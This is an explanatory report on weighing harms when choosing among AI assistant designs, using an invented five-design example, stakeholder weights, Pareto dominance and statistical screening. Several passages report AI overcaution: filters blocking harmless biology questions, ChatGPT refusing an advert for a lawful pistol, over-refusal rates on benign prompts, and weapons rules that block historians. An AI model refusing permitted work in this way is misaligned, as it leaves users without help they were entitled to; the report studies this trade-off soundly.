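# Choosing among AI designs when stakeholders weigh harms differently

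## Several designs, several harms and no agreed weights

Choosing among AI designs is a problem in multi-criteria decision analysis, which compares options that do well on some criteria and badly on others. Analysts have used it in energy policy, traffic management and nuclear emergencies. An AI system poses the same kind of problem because its developer can nearly always choose among several designs, and a design that causes less of one harm often causes more of another. Developers, users and regulators disagree about how much each harm matters, so they may disagree about which design is best.

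A *design* is a complete configuration that a developer could deploy, consisting of a trained model, its instructions, its filters and the thresholds at which the filters act. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two designs built on one trained model. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable's cybersecurity filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. The same model with a narrower margin would be a third design.

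A *harm score* is the measured amount of one kind of harm that a design causes, so lower is better. Two scores matter most for chat assistants. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the over-refusal rate as the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate as the share of toxic prompts that it answers with unsafe content. They measured both on 21 downloadable models. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied with 29.71%. An evaluator has to measure both rates because they were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models. Airavata-7B, for example, refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still complied with 11.70% of toxic ones. The harmful compliance rate is also less reliable, because the language models used as judges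 agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance.

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a developer has five designs of a chat assistant and has measured two harms for each.

| Design | Misuse requests answered (%) | Legitimate requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 24 |
| B | 8 | 14 |
| C | 13 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 2 |
| E | 9 | 16 |

To compare the designs with a single number, the developer needs *weights*. A weight fixes how much one unit of a harm counts against one unit of another, and the weights on all harms sum to 1. (Engineers also call the parameters of a neural network weights; the two have nothing to do with each other.) Write *w* for the weight on misuse, *m* for a design's misuse score and *r* for its refusal score. The *weighted harm* of the design is then

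H = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *r*.

With more than two harms, the sum has more terms. At *w* = 0.5, design B (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 14) and design D (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2) both have a weighted harm of 11. A *utility function* assigns higher numbers to better designs, and the negative of the weighted harm is one. Each value of *w* gives a different utility function. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, use the same additive form for benefits, multiplying an option's score on each attribute by a weight and adding the results. Using this form means assuming that the step from 1% to 2% of misuse answered counts exactly as much as the step from 19% to 20%, whatever the refusal score is.

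### What a weight is a weight on

A weight of 0.8 on misuse expresses a value judgment only once the units for each harm are fixed. In the example, both harms are measured in percentage points, so a weight of 0.8 means that answering one more point of misuse requests is as bad as refusing four more points of legitimate ones.

If the assistant receives a million requests a day and 1% of them are misuse, one percentage point of misuse is 100 requests and one point of refusals is 9,900. The 1% is made up, though the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* is surely right that the vast majority of requests are not malicious. A weighting of four to one in percentage points therefore becomes 396 to one in requests. Applying 0.8 and 0.2 directly to the daily counts, without this conversion, would give A a weighted harm of 47,840 and D one of 5,560. D would then rank best of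 the five, even though it answers a fifth of all misuse and the weights were meant to express great concern about misuse.

The choice of unit can also change a harm score before anyone applies weights. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, quotes Anthropic in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* as reporting that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no "fallback", a switch to a less capable model after a filter triggers. Nobody can compare this per-session rate with a per-request rate without knowing how many requests a session contains. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, give an example in which changing the unit reverses a comparison. The first model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, the second gets each step right 99% of the time, and the first uses a tenth as much energy per call. If failed tasks have to be repeated, the first model uses about a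 quarter as much energy per completed task as the second at 20 steps, but more than the second at 60 steps.

Rescaling causes the same problem less visibly. Many tools stretch the scores on each criterion so that the best candidate gets the top of the scale and the worst gets the bottom. In an example from *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009), a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses among three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. After stretching, the $200 difference fills the whole price scale from 0 to 10. The cheapest car wins with 7.0 points against 3.0 for the most expensive, which is better on mileage, performance and style. To correct for this, the buyer would have to reduce the weight on price in proportion to the narrow price range, to about 0.18. Monat's review of earlier experiments suggests that people asked to make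 this kind of correction usually adjust too little.

The UK government's 2024 guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, builds the correction into the question by asking participants to weigh the swing from the worst option to the best on each criterion. A car buyer would then give safety a low weight if all the cars under review were about equally safe, however much the buyer cared about safety in general. Either approach works if people apply it consistently. In the running example, misuse spans 16 percentage points and refusals 22. Rescaling both to the same range while keeping the weight at 0.5 would break the tie between B and D in favour of B, although neither the designs nor anyone's values had changed. Plain percentage points avoid this and keep their meaning when a sixth design is added.

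### Three parties, three weights

Refusals harm users directly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists the kinds of questions that had been triggering the biology filters on an earlier model before Anthropic loosened them, including questions about lab results, symptoms and biology homework. In Anthropic's own tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A refusal can also cost money. Townhall's *Can AI Developers Be Trusted on 2A Rights?* (2026) describes an Ohio gun shop whose co-owner wrote advertisements with ChatGPT until it declined to help with one for a lawful pistol. The article is an opinion column relaying an interview, and the columnist met few such refusals himself, so it doesn't show how often they happen. Refusals also affect some users more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts that mentioned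 Jewish people.

A developer risks annoying paying customers when its AI refuses requests and being sued when its AI is misused. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging among other things that the company had helped facilitate a mass shooting. OpenAI has since tightened what ChatGPT will discuss about weapons and attacks, under pressure from regulators, the press and campaign groups, according to Chip.pl's *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026). The Polish site's reporter thinks legal self-protection is the less official motive. Under the new rules, ChatGPT will still discuss the social background of an attack, but not the weapons used or how to obtain them, which must also block questions from some historians and journalists.

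A regulator would probably put more weight on misuse than the other two stakeholders do. It acts for people who may never have used an assistant, such as the victims of a fraud or an attack that an assistant made easier. If a dangerous answer leads to a death, the public will ask the regulator why it allowed the product, but few people complain to a regulator about an unhelpful chatbot.

Users cannot claim to decide for everybody, because they do not bear all the consequences. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) lists others whom a request can affect, including a person whose data it contains and the public at large. The developer has the power to decide, since it sets the thresholds, but it has money at stake on both sides of the trade-off and no mandate from anyone else. Researchers who build adjustable models tend to leave open who should decide. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*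 (2026), for example, offers a model with an explicit trade-off between objectives but calls the choice of which trade-offs to expose a governance question outside its scope.

The regulator has the best claim to speak for the public, but it usually relies on prohibitions and penalties, and a prohibition doesn't specify how much weight each harm should get. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes review before release as a process in which each party has a minimum standard and answers yes or no to a proposed deployment. Such standards rule out some designs but don't determine which of the others to choose. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the selection of a model's architecture as an election with one winner and the stakeholders as voters. That might produce a legitimate decision, but somebody must still decide who votes and how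 to count the votes.

In the example, the users give misuse a weight of 0.3, the developer 0.5 and the regulator 0.8. Because only 1% of traffic is misuse, even the users' weight of 0.3 makes one answered misuse request count as much as about 42 wrongful refusals. The table below shows the weighted harms, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Design | Users (0.3) | Developer (0.5) | Regulator (0.8) |
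|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.0 | 14.0 | **8.0** |
| B | 12.2 | **11.0** | 9.2 |
| C | 10.9 | 11.5 | 12.4 |
| D | **7.4** | **11.0** | 16.4 |
| E | 13.9 | 12.5 | 10.4 |

The users prefer D, the regulator prefers A, and each ranks the other's favourite last. The developer is indifferent between B and D, although D answers two and a half times as much misuse as B and refuses one-seventh as many legitimate requests. All three parties accept the same measurements and differ only in *w*.

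### Tools that return one ranking

Most software for choosing AI models makes no provision for disagreement over how to weigh harms. Siraj and Barbati reviewed the field and found many studies that trade quality against cost, but few that treat the choice as a multi-criteria decision. The two they discuss, Nowak (2026) and HugSelect, both apply one weighted score to all the alternatives. In Nowak's study, experts supply the weights for deciding whether to send business prompts to a cheaper or a stronger model.

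*HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ranks 71,274 models from the public repository Hugging Face. The user describes a need in ordinary language. A language model extracts criteria from the description and weights them according to the wording, so that "must support" counts for more than "ideally". The tool scales each candidate's scores to between 0 and 1, computes their weighted sum and returns a ranked list showing how much each criterion contributed.

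HugSelect's example is a team that wants a model for a clinical question-answering assistant. The weights are 0.25 each for the task and the licence, 0.20 for the file format, and 0.15 each for efficiency and reliability as online reviewers perceive them. These weights reflect one engineering team's priorities, inferred from one query, and leave out those of the patients whom the answers will affect. Including patients' priorities would help little, because only ten of the 30,214 review items that the tool sorted by topic concerned safety. HugSelect needs at least three reviews to score a model on a quality, so at most three of its 71,274 models could have a safety score.

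Joonbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that "different weights can produce different rankings". They let users adjust the weights and present the ranked list as support for a decision that people still have to make. For a team picking a software component for its own use, one set of weights may be enough. Problems arise when the same method settles a choice that affects other people. With the developer's weight of 0.5, a weighted ranking of the five assistants puts B and D joint first and A last, and a reader couldn't tell from the list that A is the regulator's first choice.

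HugSelect includes a sensitivity check that moves the weights by 20% in either direction and reports whether the ranking changes. If the starting weight on misuse is 0.5, the check covers 0.4 to 0.6. It would show D leading in the lower half of that range and B in the upper half, but it would never show A leading, because that requires a weight above about 0.71. The range depends on the starting weight, not on how widely stakeholders' opinions actually vary.

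How much this matters in practice will vary. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in healthcare planning, where longer opening hours compete with shorter waits. In five of six comparisons, the configuration chosen by the average weight differed from the one chosen to limit the worst case over a range of weights. In one of them, the configuration that limited the worst case did 3.63% worse at the average weight and 8.61% better in the worst case. Those stakes are modest, but they are larger in the running example, where choosing D on the users' weight gives the regulator a weighted harm of 16.4 when 8.0 was available.

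Decision analysts have a procedure for cases without agreed weights. Salo and Hämäläinen doubt that an analyst can usually obtain complete weights even from a single decision maker, and warn that people pushed to be more exact than they feel may distrust the result. The analyst therefore scores every design on every harm in fixed units and keeps all the weights that are compatible with what the stakeholders have said. Next she removes any design if another does at least as well under all of those weights and better under some, and checks that the removal was justified. She also looks for new designs that would improve on those that remain. If several are left, she can ask the stakeholders sharper questions or apply a rule for choosing one. Salo and Hämäläinen advise agreeing on that rule in advance, because different rules favour different options and members of a group may insist on the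 rule that picks their favourite.

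## Pareto dominance between designs

The users, the developer and the regulator in the running example disagree about A and D, but all three rank E below B. E answers more misuse requests than B (9% versus 8%) and refuses more legitimate ones (16% versus 14%). Anyone who wants less of both harms will prefer B, so the developer can drop E before asking anyone how they weigh the two harms.

This relation is called Pareto dominance, and it comes in three strengths. Write *h*ᵢ(X) for the score of design X on harm *i*.

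- X *weakly* dominates Y if *h*ᵢ(X) ≤ *h*ᵢ(Y) for every harm.
- X dominates Y in the *ordinary* sense if, in addition, *h*ᵢ(X) < *h*ᵢ(Y) for at least one harm.
- X *strictly* dominates Y if *h*ᵢ(X) < *h*ᵢ(Y) for every harm.

B strictly dominates E. B would dominate a design with scores of 8 and 15 only in the ordinary sense, because the two tie on misuse. Ordinary dominance is the right version for removing designs, and from here on "dominates" alone means ordinary dominance. Two designs with identical scores weakly dominate each other, so an analyst using weak dominance would remove both. An analyst using strict dominance would keep a design that ties on one harm and is much worse on all the others.

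E's weighted harm exceeds B's by *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 2 = 2 − *w*, which is between 1 and 2 points whatever the weight on misuse. Someone who rejects weighted sums should still prefer B if they want less of each harm and the table includes every harm that matters to them.

### Comparing the designs in pairs

The simplest screening algorithm compares each design with every other and removes it if any of them dominates it. With *n* designs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair takes at most one comparison per harm. The running example has 10 pairs and needs at most 20 comparisons. The 71,274 models that HugSelect ranks would form about 2.5 billion pairs. The analyst can save some work by skipping designs that have already been removed. B dominates E, for example, so B would also dominate any design that E dominates.

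When there are only two harms, sorting the designs is faster than comparing every pair. In order of rising misuse, the five designs are A, B, E, C and D, and their refusal rates are 24, 14, 16, 10 and 2. The analyst goes down the list and removes any design that doesn't lower the lowest refusal rate so far. This removes only E, whose rate of 16 is higher than B's 14. Each of the remaining designs, A, B, C and D, has fewer refusals but more misuse than the one before it. Measuring the harms usually takes far more work than comparing the designs. Testing 100 designs for five harms, with 1,000 prompts per harm, requires grading half a million answers.

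Siraj and Barbati point out that a screen of this kind depends only on how the candidates rank on each measure, so no choice of scale or weights can change the result. Only B dominates E, so if the developer had to withdraw B over a security flaw, E would be a serious candidate again. For this reason, Siraj and Barbati keep every removed model on file with dated measurements. Adding a model never brings back a removed one, but losing a dominating model can, and so can a price cut or an additional objective.

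### How many designs remain

The screen removes one design in five here. It usually removes a smaller share when there are more harms, because each additional harm gives a design another chance to score better than its rivals. To see how fast the share falls, suppose scores on different harms are statistically independent and no two designs tie. Let M(*n*, *d*) be the expected number of undominated designs among *n* designs with *d* harms.

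With one harm only the best design survives, so M(*n*, 1) = 1. With more, sort the designs by the first harm, best first. Only the *k* − 1 designs ahead of it can dominate the design in place *k*, and they already beat it on the first harm. It therefore survives exactly when it is undominated among the first *k* designs on the other *d* − 1 harms. Each of those *k* designs is equally likely to be undominated, so the probability is M(*k*, *d* − 1)/*k*. Adding up over all places gives the recursion

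M(*n*, *d*) = M(1, *d* − 1)/1 + M(2, *d* − 1)/2 + … + M(*n*, *d* − 1)/*n*.

For two harms this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The table gives the results for 100 designs, next to a common approximation, (ln *n*)^(*d*−1)/(*d* − 1)!.

| Number of harms | Expected number left out of 100 | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 18.7 |

The approximation is correct in the limit of very many designs, but at 100 designs and five harms it gives less than half the true figure. With ten harms, one design beats another on all of them with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that at least one of the other 99 designs beats a given design on all ten is at most 99/1,024. On average, at least 90 of the 100 designs should therefore be undominated.

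The result is much older than its use in machine learning. Bai, Devroye and colleagues (2005), in *Maxima in Hypercubes*, credit Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel with the exact formula and list a string of later rederivations. One of these is Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978), in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*. The formula is an integral that gives the same numbers as the recursion:

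M(*n*, *d*) = *n*/(*d* − 1)! × ∫₀¹ (1 − *x*)^(*n*−1) (−ln *x*)^(*d*−1) d*x*.

Here *x* is the chance that a randomly drawn rival dominates a given design, and (1 − *x*)^(*n*−1) is the chance that none of its *n* − 1 rivals does. The logarithm and the factorial together describe how *x* varies across designs.

Real harms are rarely independent. If they rise and fall together because some designs are better made than others, fewer designs are undominated, and in the extreme case only one is. With two harms, if reducing one always increases the other, every design is undominated. Bai and colleagues also treat an intermediate case, in which the points fill a simplex. For AI designs, this would mean that the reductions in the various harms, each suitably scaled, can't add up to more than a fixed total. The expected number of undominated designs then grows like *n*^((*d*−1)/*d*) instead of a power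 of ln *n*. For 100 designs, it is about 17 with two harms and 46 with three, compared with 5 and 14 under independence.

How many designs a dominance screen leaves depends on where the designs come from. Al Hasan and Biswas found over-refusal and harmful compliance almost uncorrelated across 21 separately built models. If the two rates were fully independent, a screen would leave between three and four of the 21 on average. More designs tend to survive when they are different settings of one filter on one model, because a stricter setting almost necessarily lowers misuse and raises refusals. In the running example, four of the five designs survive, compared with an average of 2.3 under independence, as one would expect if A to D were mostly different settings of the same safeguards.

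Splitting a harm into finer categories has the same effect as adding harms. In *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems*, Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) treat each fairness criterion for medical imaging systems as a separate objective, because improving one can worsen disparities on another. A developer could record refusal rates separately for ten groups of users for a similar reason. But the screen would then remove a design only if another did at least as well for all ten groups. Averaging over the groups to get a shorter list of designs amounts to choosing weights for the groups.

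### Measurement error

The developer estimates the scores in the table from a sample of prompts, although the discussion so far has treated them as exact. A design can therefore appear to dominate another by chance when it does not, or appear not to when it does.

Suppose the developer tests each design on 1,000 misuse prompts and 1,000 legitimate ones, drawn separately for each design. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a measured rate *p* as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and that of a difference between two independent rates as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For misuse, B's true advantage is 1 point and its standard error is

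√((0.08 × 0.92 + 0.09 × 0.91)/1,000) = 0.0125, or 1.25 points.

The true gap is therefore 0.80 standard errors, and under the normal approximation B has the lower measured misuse rate in 79% of samples. For refusals, the gap is 2 points and the standard error is 1.60, so B has the lower measured rate in 89% of samples. The two sets of prompts are independent, so the probability that B dominates E in the measured rates is 0.79 × 0.89, or about 70%.

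In most of the other samples, each design looks better on one harm, so the developer keeps both, which does little harm beyond adding some work on E. But in about 2% of samples, E appears to dominate B, and the developer discards a design that is joint best at its own weight of 0.5. A sensible procedure should guard much more strictly against wrongly discarding a design than against keeping one unnecessarily.

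The easiest improvement is to give both designs the same prompts and analyse the differences prompt by prompt. Some requests are hard for every model, and a paired analysis removes the noise from how many of them happen to be in the sample. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors and *c* is the correlation between the designs' scores, Miller's formula for the paired standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*c* × SE₁ × SE₂). With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that B's dominance appears in the data rises from about 70% to 84%. Designs built on the same model may well have a higher correlation.

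A larger sample also helps, but it would need thousands of prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for the number of test items needed to detect a given gap. By the standard formula for two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting B's advantage at the 5% level requires about 12,200 misuse prompts per design, and about 5,000 legitimate ones for refusals. Testing both designs on the same prompts roughly halves both figures if their results have a correlation of 0.5.

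A large number of prompts can also be misleading, because test sets often contain several versions of one request and designs tend to treat them alike. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. If the developer's 1,000 prompts were 100 requests in ten wordings each, and every design treated all ten alike, the sample would give only as much information as 100 prompts, and B's dominance would appear only about 39% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. An automated judge adds further errors, and more prompts won't remove them if it consistently misclassifies one design's style of answer.

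### Deciding when the evidence is good enough

B dominates E only if it does at least as well on every harm, so strong evidence on one harm can't make up for weak evidence on another. In an intersection-union test, the analyst therefore tests each harm separately and takes the largest p-value as the p-value for the whole claim. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the same test to check that a new method differs from every one of its rivals. If the unpaired samples exactly matched the true rates, the one-sided p-values for B against E would be 0.21 on misuse and 0.11 on refusals. The overall p-value would be 0.21, far too high to justify removing E. Testing several harms requires no correction, because B has to pass on all of them, but testing many pairs of designs does. With 100 designs there are 4,950 pairs, and some will pass by chance. *evalci* corrects for all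 pairwise comparisons, including those a user might prefer not to report.

Zhao and Eckman (2026), in *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability*, construct a confidence region for the true scores of all the designs together and keep a design if it is undominated at some point in that region. In the simplest version, each design has its own box, with one interval per harm. The analyst gives one design the best scores in its box and all its rivals the worst in theirs, and removes that design only if a rival still dominates it. Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, call the underlying relation strong dominance, meaning that one option's worst values match or beat the other's best.

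For 95% confidence across ten intervals (five designs, two harms), each interval may miss the true score 0.5% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, B's interval for misuse runs from 5.6% to 10.4% and E's from 6.5% to 11.5%. These overlap heavily, so E remains a candidate. Even if the measured rates equalled the true ones, the two intervals would only separate at about 24,500 misuse prompts per design. Boxes lose precision because they ignore pairing. The analyst can recover a little of it by dividing the permitted error unevenly. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) notes that this is easy as long as the shares add up to no more than the total. A larger share for misuse would help here, because B and E are hardest to tell apart on that harm.

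In return, the developer gets a guarantee that undominated designs are likely to stay on the list. Zhao and Eckman distinguish between keeping *each* undominated design with at least 95% probability and keeping *all* of them together with that probability. The developer needs the second guarantee, which is harder to achieve, because losing A would hurt the regulator and losing D would hurt the users. Neither guarantee limits how many dominated designs stay on the list, so a procedure that never removed anything would satisfy both.

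When there are many candidate designs, it can help to use the data in two stages. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a method called Pareto Testing, which estimates the undominated set on held-out data and then tests only those configurations against limits on several risks. Running fewer tests requires a smaller correction for multiple testing, which leaves more statistical power. The second stage needs new prompts because first-stage scores are noisy and some designs pass by chance.

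Finally, the developer can require a margin, and remove a design only if another beats it by at least, for example, one point on every harm. This prevents trivial differences from eliminating a design, but it also protects a bad design that ties with a better one on a single harm. Suppose two designs share a refusal filter and differ only in misuse. No sample can prove that their refusal rates are exactly equal, so the analyst needs a tolerance instead, such as "no more than half a point worse". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. It makes sense to do the same here, because otherwise a stakeholder could choose the bound that keeps their preferred design. With the traffic assumed earlier, half a point of misuse is 50 requests a day and half a point of refusals is 4,950, so the parties may disagree about the tolerance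 for the same reasons that they disagree about weights.

### Dominance per call and per completed task

More data cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing, and Siraj and Barbati's October 2026 study shows how much the unit can matter. They ask which language model an AI agent should use when each task takes many steps. Their framework excludes models that break a hard constraint, such as a data-protection rule, and then has two main stages. The first removes dominated models and requires no preferences. The second applies weights, but only if several models remain.

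Their reasoning starts from a simple formula. Suppose a model uses an amount *r* of some resource per step and gets each step right with probability ρ. A task of *L* steps succeeds only if every step is right, which happens with probability ρ^*L*. If failed attempts have to run again from the start, the expected use per completed task is *r* × *L*/ρ^*L*. A cheap, unreliable model has the advantage of a small *r*, but its ρ^*L* shrinks faster as tasks get longer. The two models use equal amounts at the crossover length

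*L*\* = ln(*r*₂/*r*₁)/ln(ρ₂/ρ₁),

where model 1 is the cheaper and less reliable one. For the pair described earlier, with 95% and 99% reliability and a tenfold gap in energy, the crossover comes at about 56 steps.

Energy, cost and time each have their own crossover length. On tasks shorter than all three, the less reliable model dominates per completed task, and on tasks longer than all three, the more reliable one does. Stakeholders' weights matter only in between. If the less reliable model uses less energy and is cheaper and faster per call, a table of only those measures makes it appear to dominate at every length. Once reliability is included, neither model dominates per step. A model that is at least as good as the other on every per-step measure, including reliability, and better on at least one, dominates for tasks of every length.

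Siraj and Barbati tested this on 15 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) from five developers, with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. In one of two synthetic tasks, the agent kept a running total of a customer's order. In the other, it changed a customer's account by calling software tools. Each model did 15 runs of 150 steps on each task, all on a single graphics card, and the researchers measured the card's power draw 20 times a second. The per-step screen on reliability, energy and time removed four models in the first task and five in the second, leaving 11 and 10. If the three scores had been independent, about six models would have remained on average. More remained probably because the more reliable models also tended to use more energy.

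In the order task, Llama 3.2 3B dominated Qwen3 8B on both energy and time per step, using 30 joules and 0.21 seconds compared with Qwen's 91 joules and 0.56 seconds. But Llama made about one error in 80 steps, while Qwen made about one in 500. Per completed task, Qwen became faster at 83 steps and more energy-efficient at 94. The formula had predicted 96 and 107 steps.

Across all pairs and both tasks, Siraj and Barbati observed 88 energy crossovers. For 72 of them, the predicted length fell within the 95% interval of the observed length. Half of the 16 misses involved a model that ran out of successful runs before the predicted point. Four more involved models of nearly equal reliability, for which a tiny error in ρ changes the prediction a lot. The match is encouraging but not a strong test, because the researchers fitted the reliabilities on the same runs they used to check the predictions,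 and with 15 runs per model the intervals are wide. One observed crossover at 49 steps, for example, has an interval from 23 to 88. Tests on real benchmarks and held-out tasks would settle the question but have not yet been done.

The reversal is consistent with the earlier point that no choice of scale can affect dominance. A change of scale, such as converting percentage points into requests per day, multiplies every design's score by the same number and leaves the order unchanged. The reversal came from converting energy per call into energy per completed task, which multiplies each model's score by a different number depending on how often that model fails.

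The same can happen with harm scores. Suppose B asks so many clarifying questions that a legitimate user makes 1.25 requests with B for every one with E. B then produces 17.5 refusals per 100 tasks to E's 16, and no longer dominates E. Before screening, a developer should therefore check whether the designs differ in how many requests people make per task and, if they do, score refusals per task. The same check applies to misuse. Someone who wants help with an attack can rephrase a refused request, so a design that refuses nine attempts in ten and complies with the tenth scores well per request but stops very few determined attackers.

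## From stakeholders' views to a set of weights

Once the developer discards the dominated designs, A, B, C and D remain. Choosing among them requires judging how bad misuse is compared with refusals, and few people can give an exact number. Most can make rougher statements, such as that misuse is worse, that it is at least twice as bad, or that they prefer B to C. Each statement rules out some weights, and the weights that satisfy all the statements form the *feasible weight set*.

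### Statements as inequalities

Salo and Hämäläinen list five kinds of statement from earlier work: rankings, rankings with a minimum gap, ratios, intervals, and comparisons between two gaps. The table below applies the first four to the running example and adds a choice between two designs. As before, *w* is the weight on misuse and 1 − *w* the weight on refusals.

| Kind | Example | Inequality | Weights left |
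|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A point of misuse is at least as bad as a point of refusals | *w* ≥ 1 − *w* | 0.5 to 1 |
| Ranking with a gap | The weight on misuse is higher by at least 0.2 | *w* − (1 − *w*) ≥ 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Ratio | A point of misuse is at least twice as bad | *w* ≥ 2(1 − *w*) | 0.67 to 1 |
| Interval | The weight on misuse is between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.3 ≤ *w* ≤ 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
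| Choice of design | B is at least as good as C | 8*w* + 14(1 − *w*) ≤ 13*w* + 10(1 − *w*) | 0.44 to 1 |

Comparing two gaps in weight requires at least three harms. If the harms were misuse, refusals and privacy leaks, a stakeholder might say that misuse outweighs refusals by more than refusals outweigh leaks.

All these inequalities are linear, meaning that they multiply each weight by a known number and add up the results. For a choice between designs, the known numbers are the differences in harm scores. Someone who considers X at least as good as Y has told the analyst that

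*w*₁(*h*₁(X) − *h*₁(Y)) + *w*₂(*h*₂(X) − *h*₂(Y)) + … ≤ 0.

Standard software can check hundreds of such inequalities at once, even with dozens of harms.

Stakeholders often find it easiest to express their views by choosing between designs. Someone who picks B over both A and D has placed *w* between 0.5 and 0.71 without naming a number. Stating an interval directly is harder than it seems because, as Salo and Hämäläinen point out, people have to give two exact numbers to define it.

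Asking stakeholders to choose between designs also avoids a confusion about units. "Answering a misuse request is worse than refusing a legitimate one" can be mistaken for the ranking in the first row, but it compares single requests, not percentage points. A percentage point is 100 misuse requests or 9,900 legitimate ones, as assumed earlier, so the statement means *w*/100 ≥ (1 − *w*)/9,900, which only rules out weights below 0.01. Someone choosing between B and C sees both scores for both designs, so the question has only one reading.

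With three harms, the possible weights fill a triangle instead of a line, and a complete ranking of the harms narrows them to one-sixth of the triangle. Some natural statements leave a set with a hole or a notch in it. For example, Salo and Hämäläinen's RICH method accepts answers such as "the most important criterion is one of these two". Suppose a stakeholder says that the most important harm is either misuse or leaks. Weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0) on misuse, refusals and leaks satisfy this, and so do (0, 0.4, 0.6). Their average, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), doesn't, because it gives refusals the largest weight. The analyst can treat "misuse first" and "leaks first" as two separate cases, each with linear inequalities.

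### When statements contradict each other

Suppose the regulator says a point of misuse is at least four times as bad as a point of refusals, which means *w* ≥ 0.8. The regulator then picks B over A, which means *w* ≤ 0.71. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the feasible set is empty.

Salo and Hämäläinen describe two ways to deal with contradictory statements. The first is to collect all the statements and then ask the person to revise or withdraw some until they are consistent. Software can find the smallest set of statements to drop, but that set might include the one the person is surest of. Withdrawing statements can also damage trust in the analysis, because if one answer was wrong, others may be too. The second is to prevent contradictions by showing the person what their earlier answers imply before each new question. The regulator would learn that a ratio of four already commits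 it to A over B. This takes more computation, and a regulator that still wants to pick B has to work out which earlier answer to change.

Vague statements contradict each other less often than precise ones, but they also rule out fewer designs. Preventing contradictions can also hide a fault in the model. The regulator may believe in the ratio of four and still find it intolerable that A refuses 24% of legitimate requests. In that case the weighted sum is wrong for this regulator because it counts every point of refusals the same, and neither answer is a mistake. An analyst who sees a contradiction should ask whether every point matters equally to the stakeholder before asking them to withdraw an answer.

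### One person's uncertainty and several people's disagreement

The users' weight of 0.3 and the regulator's 0.8 also conflict, but nobody has made an error, because each party is describing its own weight. When all the statements come from one person, they describe the same weight, so the analyst keeps only the weights that satisfy every statement, and each further answer can shrink the set. With several people, she keeps any weight that fits what at least one of them said, so adding a person can enlarge the set but never shrink it. If she put the users' and the regulator's statements into one list and required a weight to satisfy them all, she would end up with an empty set and might start looking for a mistake.

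Suppose an official is unsure of her weight and can only place it between 0.3 and 0.8. Any weight in that range could be hers, and further questions would narrow the range. Now suppose instead that the users, the developer and the regulator hold weights of exactly 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. None of them holds a weight of 0.6, and further questions would reveal nothing new. Should the analyst use only these three weights or the whole interval?

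Comparing designs in pairs at the three stakeholders' weights rules out the same designs as comparing them at every weight from 0.3 to 0.8. The difference in weighted harm between any two designs is linear in *w*, so within this interval it lies between its values at the two ends. For example, B's weighted harm minus C's is 4 − 9*w*, which is 1.3 at the users' weight, −0.5 at the developer's and −3.2 at the regulator's. A design that is at least as good as another at both ends is therefore at least as good everywhere in between. Here, both methods rule out only E.

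Using the whole interval instead of the stakeholders' separate weights can change which designs are best. If only the users and the regulator are considered, the users' best design is D and the regulator's is A, so neither ranks B first. But B is the best design at weights between 0.5 and 0.71. At 0.6, its weighted harm is 10.4, compared with 11.8 for C, 12.0 for A and 12.8 for D. With the developer included, B is already tied for best at 0.5, and the interval adds a range of weights at which B alone is best. The interval is appropriate if the parties are willing to settle on a compromise weight that none of them holds. If each party will judge the result only by its own weight, the analyst should use the separate weights.

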